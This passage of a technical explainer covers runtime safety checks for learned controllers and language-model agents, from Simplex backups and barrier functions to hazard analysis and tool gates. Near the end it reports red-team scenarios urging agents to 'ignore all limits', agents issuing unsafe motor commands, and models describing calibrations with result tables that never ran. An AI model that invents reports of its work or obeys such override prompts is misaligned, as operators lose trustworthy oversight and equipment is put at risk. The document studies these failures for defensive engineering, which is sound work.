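Nesti and colleagues used the Simplex architecture with neural networks on two real machines. On each machine, a single chip ran the network in one isolated section and the monitor and backup controller in another.

The first machine was a pendulum kept upright on a rotating arm. The researchers approximated the set of states from which the backup could recover as an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, in four dimensions for the two angles and their speeds. The monitor calculates one number from the current state, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. Control passes to the backup when the number reaches 1 and returns to the network only when it falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network began to lose control of it, and the backup restored its balance.

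The slowest exchange with the network took 3.98 milliseconds of the 4-millisecond control cycle, so the monitor also checks that the network's latest answer is fresh. A late command can be as harmful as a wrong one. A language model that needs several seconds to answer could not control a pendulum, but it would have 5 seconds on the tank.

The researchers left out one step of the pattern. Their monitor checks only the current state, although they acknowledge that guaranteeing stability requires it to predict the next one, because one bad command could carry the pendulum straight past the recoverable region. They justified the omission by citing limited computing time, the caution built into the ellipsoid, and the fact that the problem never occurred in their experiments. Those are reasonable grounds for a demonstration, but the stability guarantee no longer applies.

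The second machine was a wheeled rover in a corridor, with a top speed of about 3 metres per second. Its monitor uses laser distance measurements to check three zones around the rover. An obstacle in the outer zone limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second, and an obstacle in the middle zone limits it to 1 metre per second. If an obstacle is in the inner zone, the rover stops, and a person has to acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle.

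The width of the checker's side zones depended on an assumption about the proposer. Wider zones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor only 2 metres wide, so the researchers kept them narrow. They considered this sufficient because the network's output was limited to 1 metre per second. In a simulated cyberattack, they doubled that output to 2 metres per second. The rover still reached the end of the corridor, and the zones reduced its speed several times on the way. But the attack had removed the limit that justified the narrow zones, and one successful run is not enough to show that they are safe without it. A checker is independent of the proposer only if its margins hold for the most extreme command that the equipment can carry out.

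### When stopping is harmful

The tank and the rover can both stop. If the tank held a mixture that gives off heat as it reacts, cutting all power would stop the mixer and hot spots could form, so the safe state would require keeping the mixer running.

Switching off an aeroplane in flight does not make it safe. Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in clear airspace as a backup, since an aircraft can repeat the same safe path. Circling is safe only while the fuel lasts and no one else enters the area, so it gives people time to act but does not end the danger. Hazards that occur together can also require different responses. A drone about to hit the ground near the edge of its permitted area may have to leave the area to climb. ASTM requires a fixed priority scheme for such cases, such as choosing the recovery with the lowest risk.

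A humanoid robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its motors. If an ordinary emergency stop cuts the power, the robot falls and may hit the person who pressed the button. A safer backup controller might make the robot kneel before the power goes off. Kneeling requires working motors, balance sensors and a charged battery for a few seconds, so all of them become part of the safety function. The recoverable region also shrinks, because a robot in mid-step with a heavy box may be unable to lower itself safely. ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay stable.

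The right place for a driverless car to stop depends on what has happened. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and did not recognise that she was under the car. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a crash.

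Pulling over makes sense after many collisions, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another one. In this case, staying stopped was safer, but the car moved. In ASTM's terms, neither the monitor nor the recovery function covered the case of a person under the car. The car would have stayed still if it had needed human approval to move after a collision, as Nesti and colleagues required after a safety stop. But a car that stops on a railway crossing may have to move before anyone responds. Its designers need to specify in advance what evidence allows it to move again, and what it should do if its sensors cannot provide that evidence.

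## Correcting a proposed action before it is carried out

A safety filter changes only the current proposed action and leaves the proposer in control, whereas a backup controller replaces the proposer, at least temporarily. If the language model proposes 80 percent heater power near the temperature limit, the filter might apply 50 percent instead. When the model makes its next proposal five seconds later, the filter checks that one separately.

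Hobbs and colleagues compare switching with filtering in a simulation of a vehicle whose controller commands full acceleration towards a wall. The switching system jumps from full acceleration to full braking close to the last safe moment, while the filter reduces acceleration gradually and is slightly more conservative.

When the proposer has a short list of possible actions, such as opening or closing a valve, engineers can compute a type of filter called a shield. For commands that vary continuously, such as heater power, they more often use a control barrier function.

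### Shields

Engineers compute a shield from a formal rule and a rough model of the equipment. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, developed the method for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. An open inlet valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

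They write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", with one step per second:

G(level < 100)

G((open and X close) → (XX close and XXX close))

The first line forbids overflow. The second requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more steps. Similar lines cover running dry and a valve that has just opened.

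The rough model, called an abstraction, lists every way the water level could change after each action. It needs no probabilities or exact flow rates. The rule and the abstraction together define a game. In each round, an imaginary opponent picks any change in level that the abstraction allows, and the controller picks a valve setting. The controller loses if the rule is ever broken.

A program solves the game backwards. It first removes every state that already breaks the rule. Then it repeatedly removes states from which the opponent could force the controller into a removed state, until no such states remain. The remaining states form the winning region, which is the safe set for this rule and this abstraction. The shield permits an action only if every possible resulting state is in that region.

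For the hot-water tank, the game has 602 states, and the computer built the shield in less than a second. The shield never lets the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could bring the level to 99. A checker that tested only one second ahead would allow the valve to open at 97 litres, and the level could pass 100 litres in the second after that.

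A shield for the hypothetical tank could also need to account for later steps. Suppose the heater had to stay on for at least three steps each time it was switched on, to reduce wear on its contacts. If full power raises the temperature by up to 1 °C per step and the limit is 91 °C, the shield would forbid switching the heater on above 88 °C.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rule and that it blocks an action only when some environment consistent with the abstraction could then break the rule, so a vaguer abstraction leads to more blocked actions. The proof assumes that the abstraction is correct. If the inlet could actually deliver 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The construction treats any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the controller, so the guarantee no longer holds once such behaviour occurs.

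### Before or after the proposer chooses

A preemptive shield gives the proposer a list of permitted actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield replaces the chosen action if it is unsafe. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines a preemptive shield as a function that takes a state and returns a set of actions, and a post-posed shield as a function that takes a state and an action and returns one action.

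In the invented tank example, a preemptive shield could list the permitted heater settings in the language model's prompt. The model could still answer with a setting that is not on the list, so a program would have to check the answer anyway. A post-posed shield needs no change to the prompt and works with an already trained model that has no information about the shield.

A basic post-posed shield can replace an unsafe action with any permitted one, however different from the proposal. To preserve more of the proposer's intention, Alshiekh and colleagues let the proposer submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to cross a grid while avoiding walls and another moving robot. Only the version with three ranked choices and no penalty for unsafe ones found the best path.

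In another experiment, a simulated car with a shield never crashed while it learned to drive around a block, but the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game Seaquest, the shield made the learner's submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and left the score unchanged. These were small simulated problems, and their designers knew the relevant rules of each environment. The shield must stay in place after training, since a learner may come to rely on its replacement actions, as the pendulum controllers did.

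### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function condenses the safety of a state into one number, h. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. The condition allows h to fall quickly when the system is far from the edge of the safe set but doesn't allow it to fall at the edge, so a system that starts inside the set stays there. Mathematicians call such a set invariant, and Hobbs and colleagues call the technique active set invariance filtering.

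A controller that acts in steps needs a version for steps:

h at the next step ≥ (1 − γ) × h now

The designers choose γ between 0 and 1. It is the largest share of the remaining margin that one step may use up.

For the invented tank, the limit is the 91 °C threshold worked out for the backup controller, so h = 91 − temperature. Full power adds 1 °C per step, and γ is one quarter. At 89 °C, the language model proposes 80 percent power.

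1. The margin h is 91 − 89 = 2 °C.
2. This step may use a quarter of the margin, or 0.5 °C.
3. Heating by 0.5 °C takes 50 percent power, so any setting from 0 to 50 percent is permitted.
4. The permitted setting closest to 80 percent is 50 percent, and the filter applies it.

Step 4 is an optimisation:

minimise (applied power − proposed power)², subject to heating ≤ h ÷ 4 and power between 0 and 100 percent

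The table compares this filter with a simple switching rule that turns the heater off whenever the proposal would take the next reading above 91 °C. The model proposes 80 percent every time.

| Reading | Margin h | Power after the filter | Power after the switching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 °C | 4 °C | 80% | 80% |
| 88 °C | 3 °C | 75% | 80% |
| 89 °C | 2 °C | 50% | 80% |
| 90 °C | 1 °C | 25% | 80% |
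| 90.6 °C | 0.4 °C | 10% | Off |
| 91 °C | 0 °C | Off | Off |

The filter intervenes earlier and more gently. If the model kept proposing 80 percent power from 89 °C, the margin would shrink by a quarter at each step and fall to about 0.1 °C after ten steps, without reaching zero. A recipe that needs the liquid held at 90 °C could run under this filter, since 25 percent power may be enough to replace the heat the tank loses. With a larger γ, the filter would intervene less often but more abruptly.

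Choosing h is harder when a command affects the hazard only indirectly. For a rover driving at an obstacle, the distance alone will not do. The command changes the acceleration, and the distance reacts only later, through the speed. Subtracting the braking distance solves the problem:

h = distance − speed² ÷ (2 × maximum deceleration)

This h becomes negative as soon as the rover can no longer brake in time.

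A filter with an explicit formula for h doesn't need a backup controller to calculate its correction. It searches all available actions, so it can use the whole safe set, whereas a switching system has to stay where its one backup can recover. Finding a large safe set with a usable formula is difficult. For complicated equipment, engineers can instead simulate a backup manoeuvre at every step and derive the limits from that, but the filter then needs a backup controller again.

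### Filters on robots that follow instructions

Most of the recent experiments concern vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. These models learn from demonstrations and have no built-in representation of free space. Two teams tested filters on the same model, π0.5, in simulated scenes with obstacles near the objects the arm had to move.

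*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and any object it holds. The method divides the space around the robot into small cells and marks the occupied ones. It then solves Poisson's equation over the free space to get a smooth function h that is zero on every obstacle surface and positive elsewhere, like the temperature in an evenly heated room whose walls are kept at zero degrees. The filter checks hundreds of points on the arm against this function and finds the safe joint speeds closest to those that would follow the model's plan.

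Speed was the main obstacle on real hardware. Updating a grid of 1-centimetre cells across the whole workspace took about 260 milliseconds, while a 3-centimetre grid with a finer patch around the task took under 9 milliseconds. On the real arm, the filter ran 150 times per second, but the system requested a new plan from the model only 10 times per second.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) uses a simpler geometry. Five ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, and one covers the hazard. A vision-language model names the object to avoid, a detector finds it in the camera images, and the filter then tracks it from frame to frame.

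| Test | Tasks completed | Episodes with a collision | Completed without a collision | Source of state information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues, no filter | 49.1% | 76.9% | 18.3% | – |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, with filter | 55.5% | 8.8% | 52.1% | Noise-free simulated sensing |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan, no filter | 62.9% | 65.6% | 29.4% | – |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan, with filter | 61.4% | 27.3% | 50.4% | Simulated colour and depth images, then tracking |

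The two pairs of rows are not comparable, because the hazards move in Agarwal and Raghunathan's test and the papers count collisions differently. Agarwal and Raghunathan count any unscripted movement of the hazard by more than 1 millimetre as a collision. Counting only recorded contacts between robot and hazard lowers the collision rate from 53.9 to 13.2 percent.

Wilkinson and colleagues compared their filter with an earlier one that protects only the gripper. Both prevented most collisions, but preventing a collision often left the task unfinished. Their filter had a third as many collisions as the earlier one, but about the same share of tasks completed without a collision, 52.1 against 54.4 percent. Some failures occurred because the model kept reaching for an object the filter blocked it from touching. In another group of tasks, the filter reduced completions from 49.5 to 39 percent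 but nearly doubled safe completions.

There is less evidence from real robot arms. Agarwal and Raghunathan report that a small arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it. The arm finished the task 11 times with the filter and 13 times without it. Wilkinson and colleagues showed their filter working on a real arm among clutter and moving obstacles but gave no collision rates for that arm.

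In Agarwal and Raghunathan's results, the filter corrected about a quarter of all control steps, or roughly five per second. Such a filter works almost continuously, so engineers would have to set the target for its integrity level in dangerous failures per hour.

Other filters get their information from learned components. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) reads part of the robot model's own attention, the internal weights that show which parts of the image influenced its output. This saves computing time, but the filter may also miss an obstacle that the model overlooks. The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) is itself learned. When two obstacles stood close together, it sometimes steered the arm away from one and into the other. The arm also tended to jitter in front of an obstacle, and in some episodes the filter moved it out of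 the camera's view.

Language models that plan in words usually get a different kind of filter. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) mentions Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of actions while the model generates its answer. Agent-C complied perfectly on retail and airline benchmarks. This is close to preemptive shielding, but those tasks involve no moving equipment. The paper also cites work that combines barrier functions with language-model planners, and concludes that checks on the plan cannot replace checks on the movement. On the tank, a plan to "warm the batch gently" could satisfy every written rule and still contain one setting that is too high.

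### What the guarantee depends on

The promise that h never becomes negative is a theorem with conditions. Each can fail on the tank in its own way.

**The model of the equipment.** Suppose the tank is half full and full power adds 2 °C per step. At 89 °C the filter still permits 50 percent power, which now uses half the margin below 91 °C instead of a quarter. The liquid approaches 91 °C faster but does not pass it, because the filter recalculates at each reading. In this simple case, a γ of one quarter keeps the liquid within the limit as long as it warms at up to four times the rate the designers assumed. With γ at 1, even a small error could carry the liquid over the limit. The allowances between 91 °C and 95 °C for delay and residual heat would still be too small for a half-full tank, so the designers could not rely on γ alone.

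Other disturbances do not shrink when the heater power is reduced. Hobbs and colleagues describe robust barrier functions, which must satisfy the condition for every disturbance within a stated bound. If warm liquid from the inlet could add up to 0.3 °C per step, the heater could add only 0.2 °C at 89 °C, so the filter would apply 20 percent power.

**The filter needs enough control over the hazard.** Above 89.8 °C, the inlet may raise the temperature by more than a quarter of the margin. The condition then cannot hold even with the heater off, because the heater cannot cool. The designers would have to let the filter close the inlet valve as well. A robot arm has the same problem with an obstacle that approaches faster than the arm can move away.

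When no permitted action exists, the filter's optimisation has no solution and the filter needs a fixed response. Agarwal and Raghunathan's program carries out the unfiltered action and records the event, which is one reason they call the reduction in collisions an empirical result. On the tank, this would apply 80 percent power when the margin is smallest. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for such cases, so a complete filter usually contains a small Simplex system.

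The filter needs **a correct estimate of the state**. If the thermometer reads 5 °C too low, the filter receives a reading of 84 °C when the liquid is at 89 °C and permits full power. It would keep the reading below 91 °C, but the liquid could reach almost 96 °C.

Agarwal and Raghunathan measured how a robot's collision rate depends on the information its safety filter has about a hazard that moves 300 millimetres. Without a filter, 46 percent of episodes had a collision. The rate fell to 30.3 percent when the filter used only the hazard's starting position, 22.4 percent when it tracked the hazard, and 18.4 percent when it had the hazard's exact shape and movement. Even exact information therefore left most of the collisions that occurred when the filter used only the starting position. The filter also approximates how the arm's links move, leaves the elbow and upper arm unguarded, and does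 not account for the hazard's movement between updates.

In 6 of 624 episodes, the vision-language model named the wrong object, and the filter guarded that object instead of the hazard. This is a worse kind of error, and averages can hide it. Wilkinson and colleagues avoid naming hazards by treating everything as an obstacle except the objects the robot must touch for its task. Their guarantee still does not cover an obstacle that no sensor has detected, or a held object that slips far in the gripper.

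### A guarantee or a probability

These conditions require limits that hold without exception. Nobody can state the largest error of a neural network that locates a hand in a camera image, as a manufacturer can for a thermometer within its rated range. Probabilistic filters therefore guarantee only that the system will stay in the safe set with at least a certain probability over a stated period.

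Conformal prediction can provide such a figure by deriving an error margin from past errors. Suppose a camera estimated the tank's temperature, and 95 percent of its errors on a set of test images were below 2 °C. The filter could subtract 2 °C from its limit, and the true temperature would be within 2 °C of the estimate about 19 times in 20, but only if future images resemble the test images. The errors may also cluster where they do most harm, for example when steam from hot liquid clouds the lens. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point to newer methods whose error margins depend on the system's state. They also want perception components to report "unknown" when their assumptions fail, so that a checker does not treat a guess as a fact.

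Bensalem and colleagues argue for probability bounds throughout a language-model agent. They propose separate checks on the instructions, on the operating conditions and on the movement, each with its own probability of holding. The combined figure does not require the checks to fail independently:

probability that all three hold ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each check holds with probability 0.99, all three hold with probability at least 0.97. This bound does not assume that the checks fail independently, the false assumption that undermined N-version programming. But it is weak by the standards of functional safety, because it allows a failure probability of up to 3 percent, while the tank's cut-off is allowed to fail in at most 0.2 percent of demands.

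The period a probability covers matters as much as its value. A filter that works with probability 0.999999 at each step could fail about six times a year if it runs 6.3 million steps a year. Most failures would do no harm at 60 °C, so the designers would need the probability for steps near the limit, where they have the least data. Bensalem and colleagues list two related problems as unsolved: estimating bounds from steps that influence one another, and keeping the bounds valid as conditions drift.

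They object to shields because a shield needs a model of how the environment responds to actions, and they argue that no such model is available for the environments of language-model agents. This is convincing for an agent that sends e-mails or edits files, because nobody can list every consequence of those actions, but it is much weaker for the tank. A shield or barrier function models the equipment, and the tank heats the same way whether a language model, a person or a thermostat chose the setting.

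A deterministic guarantee also carries uncertainty, because it protects the tank only when its assumptions hold, and the proof does not establish how often they do. The designers can make those assumptions credible with a good thermometer, a worst-case heating rate and a heater that can always switch off, so they have little reason to settle for a probability. A robot that has to recognise people in camera images has no such worst case, so its designers can claim only a probabilistic guarantee for the filter. They can back up the filter with a limit on speed and force that does not depend on the camera.

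## Specifying which actions are safe

Shields, barrier functions and backup controllers all enforce a rule that someone has already written, such as "the liquid must never exceed 95 °C". Such a rule is easy to write when there is one obvious danger. For a machine with dozens of commands, engineers must search systematically for the dangerous ones, then turn each finding into a condition that a program can evaluate.

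### From a hazard to a constraint

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a widely used method for finding when a command would be unsafe. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw the control structure, showing which controller sends which commands and what feedback it receives. For each command, they look for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard, then work out how those circumstances could arise.

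As *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) explains, STPA looks for unsafe interactions between parts, whereas a fault tree traces component failures. STPA therefore suits a language model better. If the model proposes 80 percent heater power at 93 °C, no component has failed, so a fault tree could easily omit the case.

A command can be unsafe in four ways.

| Way of being unsafe | Example on the tank |
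|---|---|
| Missing when needed | No controller cuts the power when the reading reaches 91 °C |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The model commands 80 percent at a reading of 93 °C |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The model switches the heater on before filling the tank, while the thermometer still hangs in air |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | A setting of 80 percent, given at 88 °C, stays in force for a minute and adds 9.6 °C |

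*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a standard form for each finding that gives the source, type, command, context and hazard. The second row becomes "the language model gives a heater command above zero while the reading is 91 °C or higher, which leads to liquid above 95 °C". Reversing this sentence gives the safety constraint that no heater command above zero may take effect while the reading is 91 °C or higher. The context is the easiest part for analysts to get wrong. One way to find it is to list the variables the controller tracks, such as temperature and level, and go through their combinations.

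In the last step, analysts look for two kinds of causes, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). The controller may issue an unsafe command, perhaps because its thermometer reads too low. Or it may issue the right command but the equipment does not carry it out, perhaps because the power switch's contacts have welded shut. A checker that only inspects commands can do nothing about the second kind.

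The lists grow quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with 20 commands can yield 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. Researchers have therefore started to use language models for the analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that they worked through this kind of checklist effectively, with people reviewing the results. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) points out that such a tool is itself relevant to safety, and applies STPA to it. The hazards it finds include a report issued with unresolved validation errors and a tampered system description that influences the analysis. If the same language model proposed the tank's commands and drafted its hazard list, it could overlook the same hazard in both tasks.

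### Three rules for the tank

The tank's designers can cover all four rows of the table with three rules. In the formulas, G again means "at every step", the arrow means "whenever the left side holds, the right side must too", and F with a time range means "at some moment in this range".

| Rule in words | Formula |
|---|---|
| The checker may pass on a heater setting above zero only if the reading is below 91 °C | G(new setting > 0 → reading < 91) |
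| The heater may run only if the tank is at least 40 percent full | G(heater power > 0 → level ≥ 40) |
| When the reading reaches 91 °C, the power switch must be open within 5 seconds | G(reading ≥ 91 → F[0, 5 s] switch open) |

The first rule concerns one action in one state, so a program can evaluate it from the proposed setting and a single reading. The 91 °C figure comes from the earlier calculation, which subtracted allowances for delays, residual heat and sensor error from 95 °C. The designers should record this calculation so that anyone who later installs a slower switch knows which rule to recalculate.

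The second rule is there because the first depends on it. The 91 °C figure holds only for the heating rate the designers assumed, and they have confirmed that rate only for a tank at least 40 percent full (an invented figure, like the others). The formula refers to the heater's power and not just to new commands, so it also applies if somebody drains the tank during heating. The checker therefore has to act slightly before the level reaches 40 percent.

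The third rule adds a timing condition. It applies regardless of what the model did before, so it covers a command that never arrives, arrives late or lasts too long. It places a requirement on the switch as well as the checker.

None of the three rules would prevent the inlet valve from admitting liquid at 98 °C. Preventing that requires a fourth rule and a thermometer in the inlet pipe, which the designers will add only if their analysis includes the valve.

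### A specification that includes other drivers

The heater's maximum power limits the worst case for the tank, but the worst case on a road depends on what other people do. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed rules for this situation called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Their starting point is that a car whose electronics never fail can still crash because of a bad driving decision.

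Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) aims to guarantee that a car will never cause an accident. No rule can guarantee that it will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot prevent the cars around it from steering into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base RSS on the legal duty to take reasonable care and formalise five common-sense rules. The first is not to hit anyone from behind. The others concern cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and avoiding accidents where possible.

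For the first rule, they imagine the worst reasonable case. The car in front brakes hard. The car behind needs some time to respond and may even be accelerating during it. Then it brakes too, but less hard. The smallest safe distance is the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² ÷ (2 b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2 b_max)

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. The symbols have these meanings:

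| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v_r, v_f | Speeds of the rear and the front car |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car |
| a | The most the rear car accelerates during the response time |
| b_min | The least the rear car brakes afterwards |
| b_max | The hardest the front car brakes |

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10 metres at its original speed during the response time, 0.25 metres more by accelerating, and 55.1 metres while braking from 21 metres per second. The front car covers 25 metres while braking, so the safe distance is about 40.4 metres.

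When the gap becomes smaller than this, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never hits the car in front, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to confirm the result for straight-ahead driving.

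The proof assumes that the front car does not drive backwards and never brakes harder than b_max, which the rear car cannot measure. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and the rear car hits it even though it kept exactly the prescribed distance. Designers could assume that every car in front can stop instantly, but the required gap would then be 65.4 metres, which would obstruct traffic on a busy road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set values such as b_max.

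*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because it depends on what a society accepts. The specification therefore includes a decision about acceptable risk, expressed as a braking rate. For the tank, that kind of decision is in the tolerable rate of one overheating in a thousand years, not in the 91 °C figure.

### The same command in two states

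All the rules so far refer to the system's state. For example, whether "heater to 80 percent" is safe depends on the temperature. This is easy to forget when commands arrive as text, because a sentence can look harmless or alarming by itself.

Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, tested whether language models can judge commands to industrial controllers. They built 15 pairs of cases in which the same command is safe in one machine state and unsafe in the other. One of their three systems is a mixing tank, where "Switch the heater on" is allowed at 40 °C and forbidden at 92 °C. In another, a machine may run at 100 revolutions per minute only while nobody interrupts a protective light beam. A model got credit for a pair only if it allowed the safe case and denied the unsafe one. Four models received the command alone, then the command with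 the rules, and finally both with the machine state.

| Model | Pairs correct, command only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |

Models solved the three pairs without the state only by chance, since repeated calls gave different answers to identical inputs. Ordinary accuracy figures would have hidden the problem. Given only the commands, Mistral 7B allowed everything and Mistral Small denied everything, yet Mistral Small answered 33 of 50 cases correctly and Mistral 7B only 17, because more of the test cases were unsafe than safe.

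A short proof explains the zeros. Suppose the right answer for a command c is "allow" in state s₁ and "deny" in state s₂. A model that sees only c receives the same input in both states.

1. If the model is deterministic, it gives the same answer twice, and one of the two is wrong.
2. If the model answers at random, let q be its probability of saying "allow".
3. It is right about s₁ with probability q and right about s₂ with probability 1 − q.
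4. The expected number of right answers is q + (1 − q) = 1 out of 2, whatever q is.

Guessing is therefore no better on average than always giving the same answer. The proof assumes nothing about the model's size or training, so it applies to the most capable model as well as the four small ones tested. A filter that reads only text has the same limit. Llama-Guard 3, a model that flags harmful content, flagged none of 28 commands whose safety depended on the machine's state. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but it also flagged 26 of 49 commands labelled harmless.

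Supplying the state makes a correct decision possible but does not ensure it. Llama 3.1 received all the information it needed and still denied 94 percent of the cases. The state values in the test were complete, current and clearly named, which real plant data often are not. Larger models might do much better under these conditions, but the test did not include any.

A short program that applied the rules directly got all 15 pairs right, which shows that the rules and the state are enough to reach a decision. It doesn't show that the decisions are safe, because Taukoor and colleagues used the same rules to decide which answers counted as correct. If a rule had contained a wrong limit, the answer key would have contained it too, and the program would still have scored 15 out of 15. Showing that the decisions are safe would require comparing them with an independent source, such as measurements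 on the equipment or rules that another engineer derived from the hazards. Only one of the three systems in the test used rules from a real controller, and nobody executed the commands on a machine.

A program should therefore first translate the text into a command, then read the machine's state from a trusted source and evaluate all the rules before allowing the command. A temperature given in the command does not count as trusted. The state must also still be valid when the command takes effect, so the tank's checker reads its own thermometer at the moment of the decision and allows 1 °C for warming before the next reading.

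### Gates between agents and tools

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that run a calculation, edit a file or move a motor. Designers can therefore put a checker between the agent and its tools to inspect each call before it runs.

*APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with such a gate. The agent analyses data at a synchrotron, a large source of intense X-rays. It has 61 tools, some of which can move the motors that position equipment in the beam. Before any motor command goes out, ordinary code runs five checks.

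| Check | What it blocks | What it needs besides the command |
|---|---|---|
| Soft limits | A target outside the permitted range | The range |
| Limit switches | Movement past the end of travel | The state of the switches |
| Move size | A single move of more than half the motor's travel | The current position |
| Velocity | A speed outside the permitted bounds | The bounds |
| Jog duration | Continuous movement that lasts too long | A time limit |

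The test of the gate used 50 scenarios designed to provoke unsafe moves, including an instruction to ignore all limits. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, were tested on each scenario. With the checks in code, none of the 200 trials produced an unsafe command. When the same rules were only in the model's instructions, 15 trials did. Nine of those trials involved very large moves, and four involved targets outside the range.

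The comparison is good evidence against relying on written instructions, although the baseline ran each scenario only once. Tripathi and colleagues call the zero a result "by construction", since the code blocks the kinds of command that the scenarios try to provoke. No model found a way around the gate in these trials, but the motors were simulated, and the result does not establish that five rules cover every way to damage the equipment.

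The same system has a second gate, for reports. Models sometimes described a calibration in detail, with a table of results, although no calibration had run. The program now blocks any answer that contains a tool call if no tool ran. The tank could also need this check, because an operator may stop watching if the model reports that it has turned the heater down when the command never went out.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) replaces fixed checks with a small language in which users write their own rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For a household robot, the trigger might be "pour", the condition that the target is not on a list of things that may get wet, and the response "stop". The other responses are to ask the user, to carry out a predefined action, or to have the language model examine its own plan. Having the model examine its own plan returns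 the decision to the untrusted component, so that response would not count as a checker for a safety function.

In AgentSpec, "stop" ends the agent's task, but a tank heater already at 80 percent would stay there. The designers would have to choose the predefined action "heater off" instead.

In tests with a simulated household robot, hand-written rules cut the share of hazardous tasks completed to zero in all ten categories. Without the rules, it was as high as 79 percent in one category. Completion of safe tasks fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. As with the rule evaluator, the people who wrote the rules had descriptions of the risks in the test set, so rules that a language model wrote from examples are a better guide to how well rules handle unfamiliar hazards. On the household tasks, 96 percent of the actions these rules blocked were hazardous, but they caught only 71 percent of the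 hazards. In some categories, what counted as hazardous was also a matter of judgement. The rules flagged all 24 programs in a category called "unsafe deserialization", but the researchers then let them run because the programs could do no harm.

Rules of this kind react to the next action, whereas *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) is designed to warn earlier. Its example is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Walking to the front door breaks no rule, but it makes a violation more likely. ProbGuard reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as "stove on" and "agent in kitchen", and counts how often one situation followed another in past runs. It uses these frequencies to calculate the probability that the agent will stay within the rule. If that probability is 0.86 and the user has required 0.9, ProbGuard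 adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

In household tasks, these warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 percent and kept 80 percent of the original task completion. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by up to 94 percent, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with warnings. In a driving simulator, warnings came up to 15.8 seconds before a violation at a setting that caused no false alarms, but in one scenario the most lenient setting gave only a hundredth of a second of warning. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each driving model from 30 runs, which they acknowledge is far too few for a formal guarantee.

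An agent can ignore a warning in its prompt. In the tank example, a prediction of this kind could reduce demands on the cut-off, much as a good operator does, but the designers could not use it to justify lowering the cut-off's required integrity level.

### Permitted actions with a forbidden result

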